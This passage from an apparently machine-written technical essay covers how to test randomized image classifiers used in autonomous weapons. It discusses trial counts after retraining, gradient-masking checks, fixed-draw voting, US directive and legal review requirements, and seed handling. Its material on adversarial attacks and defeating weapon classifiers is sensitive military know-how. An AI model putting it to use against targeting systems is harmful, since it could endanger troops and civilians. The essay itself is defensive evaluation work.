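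A buyer therefore needs to know the robust accuracy under adaptive attacks as well as the result of the 299 trials. Robust accuracy has no confidence level in the same sense. Testing on more images gives a more precise figure for a given attack, but it does not show how likely an enemy is to find a better attack.

### What retraining does to earlier results

Retraining a network changes the parameters that the trials tested, so the old results are for a network no longer in service. This happens whether the retraining is meant to counter new camouflage or to replace a model the enemy has learned. A force that replaces five networks every month would need 12 × 1,495 = 17,940 trials a year to keep showing 99% for each.

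Recorded images make this manageable. A computer that classifies 30 images a second could process all 17,940 in about ten minutes. Developers can reuse the recordings to test each new version, as long as they neither train on them nor use them to choose between versions. This is hard to ensure, because the images a network got wrong are the ones its developers most want to train on.

Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. Suppose a supplier submits ten versions, each right exactly 99% of the time, and each is tested on 299 new trials. If each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. A buyer who sees only the version that passed would have far too much confidence in it, so the contract should require the supplier to report every attempt.

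Testers have to create new attacks for each new version of the network. An image made to fool last month's network may fail against this month's only because it was tailored to the old one. The old images are still worth keeping and rerunning, because retraining can bring back a weakness that an earlier version had lost.

### Why randomness makes attack tests noisy

A randomized classifier makes it harder to compare possible attacks, both for a tester and for an attacker who sends queries. Suppose the classifier labels one altered image correctly on 50% of random draws and another on 45%. The tester needs about 800 draws for each image for the difference to reach two standard errors. An attack may require hundreds of such comparisons for every photograph in the test.

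The final average is much less noisy. With 10,000 photographs and one draw for each, a robust accuracy of 50% has a standard error of only half a percentage point. So a published figure can be precise and still be far too high if noise prevented the attack from finding the most damaging alterations.

Noise can also make a defense look worse than it is, if the tester tries each image repeatedly and counts a single misclassification as a successful attack.

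According to Lucas and colleagues, randomness also prevents testers from quickly checking whether the loss changes smoothly with the input, which would help them tell a robust network from one that merely masks its gradients. It weakens black-box attacks, which testers use to expose such masking, and testers often have to design a new attack for each kind of randomness. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a random defense also supply a fixed version for testing. They suggest that if a black-box attack works much better on the fixed version, the randomness may have been hiding a weakness.

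A random choice among a few networks avoids most of these problems. With five networks, for example, the tester can run all five on an altered image and add up the probabilities of choosing the ones that are wrong. The sum is the exact chance of a mistake on that image, so the tester doesn't need to make any random draws.

### A grid search for fixed defenses

Fixed defenses allow a test that does not rely on gradients at all. An exhaustive search for adversarial examples is impossible, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, but it is possible to search thoroughly in a few directions. The method that Lucas and colleagues built, called Subspace Grid-sweep, works as follows:

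1. Choose between one and six directions, all at right angles to one another, in the space of images.
2. Divide each direction into equal steps, and classify the altered image at every point of the resulting grid that lies within the limit on changes.
3. Classify the same number of random points, because a grid misses anything between its points and covers the edge of the allowed region poorly.
4. Run PGD, letting it move only in the chosen directions.
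5. Compare the test images that each method managed to fool.

If the grid finds many adversarial examples that PGD misses, the defense is probably masking its gradients.

Lucas and colleagues tried the method on an undefended network and on k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that sets all but the largest values in each layer of a network to zero. Other researchers had already shown that this defense masks gradients, which made it a good test case. Lucas and colleagues limited changes to each image to a distance of 0.5, measured the same way as a certified radius. The table shows the share of vulnerable images that each method found, counting an image as vulnerable if any of the methods fooled the network on it.

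| Search method | Undefended network | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random points | 99% | 88% |
| PGD, one start | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 10 starts | 100% | 86% |
| PGD, 20 starts | 100% | 91% |

PGD with ten starts found every vulnerable image on the undefended network, but on the defended one it missed some even with 20 starts. The gap between PGD and the grid grew with the number of directions. With one direction, the grid found 97% of the vulnerable images and PGD with 20 starts found 96%. With six, the grid found 100% and PGD found 83%. PGD should have a growing advantage over the grid as the space gets larger, so this is strong evidence that the gradients were misleading.

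The test suits fixed classifiers because they need to classify each point only once. With six directions and nine steps in each, the grid has up to 9^6 = 531,441 points. A randomized classifier that was right 95% of the time at every point would make about 26,600 mistakes in one pass over the full grid, and the tester would have to repeat each query many times to distinguish real weak spots from chance errors.

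A grid search only checks whether the gradient attack can be trusted. If it finds nothing, that does not prove the network is robust, because the search covers at most six of 3,072 directions. Testers of a weapon could choose more meaningful directions, such as the width, contrast and angle of painted stripes, the distance to the truck and the position of the sun. A computer that classifies 30 images a second would take about five hours to classify half a million simulated views.

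### Fixing the draws in advance

Some randomized defenses can be made deterministic without losing much. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) make the random draws once, before the classifier is deployed, and take a majority vote over them. The same input then always gets the same label, which they consider important for critical decisions.

They prove that the vote will usually withstand attack on any input where no alteration fools the random classifier close to half the time. The guarantee needs a number of draws proportional to

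(1/η²) · log(|A|/δ)

where η is the safety margin below one half, |A| is the number of alterations available to the attacker, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With their constant of 100, a margin of 0.1 and changes of up to 8 brightness steps to each color value of a CIFAR-10 image, this comes to tens of millions of draws. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested a fixed version of a defense in which three quarters of the filters in a network's first layer are random. The original version draws new filters for every decision. They instead trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed filters, and compared the networks' vote with a vote over 30 new draws of the original.

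| Attack on CIFAR-10 images | 11 fixed networks | 30 new draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| One-step attack | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| AutoAttack | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The fixed networks did slightly better in every row. But both versions did better against AutoAttack than against PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. This suggests that the attacks were not working properly, so the true robust accuracy of both versions may be lower. The comparison is still encouraging for testers, because it gives no sign that the hidden draws helped.

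### What official rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 text as the latest. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, so the requirements described here, which come from the 2023 text, may have changed. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. With yearly reviews, the rules for testing a weapon could change several times while it is in service.

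The 2023 text requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated" against adaptive adversaries using realistic countermeasures. An acceptance test on ordinary images alone would not meet this requirement. The directive also requires the military services to design AI that is resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing, and to use technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. It gives no reliability percentage or number of trials, and leaves minimum thresholds to the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, standards for operational tests to DOT&E, and guidance on testing AI to the chief digital and AI officer.

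For changes after fielding, the directive requires testers to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data, which favors frequent retraining. But it also requires further testing of every change made after the first operational tests, to make sure the change has not weakened critical safety features. The directive encourages automated tools such as simulation for this testing.

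Testers must also look for new "operating states", which the directive defines as variables or vectors that reflect the status of the system. The definition does not mention random choice, but a variable that records which of five networks is active seems to fit it. If so, adding a sixth network creates a new state, and DOT&E can require separate tests of how the weapon behaves in it. Changes to how the weapon moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system.

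Most weapons that select and engage targets without further human action also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if changes to its algorithms or in the expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. A force that plans to rotate models would therefore benefit from seeking approval for the whole pool, the range of probabilities and the retraining procedure at the start. The directive exempts some weapons, including those that engage only targets an operator has selected, from senior review but not from testing. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

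Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a June 2026 letter that foreign adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons, DefenseScoop reports. The United States could lose access to bases if an accident killed allied troops or civilians. Such an enemy would look for an input that makes a weapon attack the wrong target, and a single bad network in a pool might be enough to cause the accident.

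New weapons also need legal review. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of new weapons and of modifications. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

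### Random choice and unforeseeable behavior

A randomized classifier need not be unpredictable in the sense that matters to a commander, so a weapon that uses one is not necessarily what the Red Cross wants to ban. If a weapon picks one of five networks at random, and testers have shown that each mistakes a bus for a military truck less than 1% of the time, the commander knows that the risk of that mistake is below 1% whichever network the weapon picks.

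A fixed network can be less predictable than a random choice among five networks. It always gives the same answer to the same image, but people may not know what that answer will be for a vehicle unlike any in the training data, because no one would have thought to test it. Randomizing does not remove this uncertainty, since each of the five networks may also behave strangely on unfamiliar inputs.

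Testers can measure how much the random choice of network matters by running all five networks on the same recorded images. If the networks agree on 95% of them, the choice can affect the outcome only on the remaining 5%. An investigator or lawyer could then check whether any of those images show civilians.

Testers can check every possible choice separately only when there are few of them. Random resizing and padding has 12,528 patterns, so running 299 trials on each would require about 3.7 million trials, which is feasible with recorded images but not with live ones. The Barrage of Random Transforms varies the strength of its transformations continuously, so testers can sample its behavior but can't test every case. Of the random defenses, a choice among a few networks is the easiest to reconcile with rules on predictability.

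### Recording and limiting the draws

A computer usually makes random numbers from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers, so an investigator who has the seed, the software and the sensor data can replay a decision exactly. Without the seed, a force might be unable to explain why a drone attacked a bus after showing no such error in tests.

An attack drone normally destroys its own records when it explodes, so the crew would have to create the seed before launch, keep a copy at the base, and have the drone transmit its images if the link allows. A recovered drone poses little risk to secrecy if every flight gets a new, unpredictable seed, since the enemy learns only that drone's past choices. The list of seeds at the base is a greater risk, because an enemy who stole the seeds for missiles already in storage could predict every draw those missiles would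 make.

Drawing one network per mission makes the weapon's behavior easier to understand, because it acts as a fixed classifier for the whole flight. It cannot call a vehicle a truck in one frame and a bus in the next because it switched networks. But a single draw also gives the enemy time to identify the network in use. In the introductory game with models A and B, the best attack succeeded 55% of the time when the draw was secret and 85% when it leaked. If the enemy identified the model halfway through a raid and could switch attacks at once, it would succeed about 70% of the time overall. That is still below the 80% it would achieve against model B alone, and randomizing would remain worthwhile unless the enemy knew the draw for more than five sixths of the raid. The enemy could switch between decoys during a raid, but it could not repaint a truck.

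The defender also loses the benefit of randomly drawing a network again and again while a vehicle stays in view. If each drone in a group draws its own network, the defender recovers some of that benefit, and an enemy who identifies one drone's network learns little about the others.

Restricting the draw to approved networks keeps untested behavior out of the field. It also gives the enemy a short list to prepare for, and any of the testers, contractors and reviewers who have that list could leak it. A larger pool would be harder to prepare for, but each added network takes another 299 trials. In BARRE's CIFAR-10 tests, going from one ResNet-20 network to five raised robust accuracy by 5.4 points. For a weapon, the same step would add 1,196 trials to every new version of the pool.

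Finally, a buyer can require the worst network, rather than the average, to meet the standard. This keeps the draw secret, and the result still holds if the draw leaks. But applying the rule to attacks would exclude networks that are weak alone but useful in a mixture, such as the converted spiking network that Rathbun and colleagues' mixture used 27% of the time. It makes more sense to require every network to meet the standard for ordinary accuracy and for errors that endanger civilians, and to judge resistance to attack by the mixture as a whole if the draw is likely to stay secret. To find the worst network, testers have to build the best attack they can against each one. An enemy could use the resulting file to fool every network in the pool, so it needs at least as much protection as the parameters.
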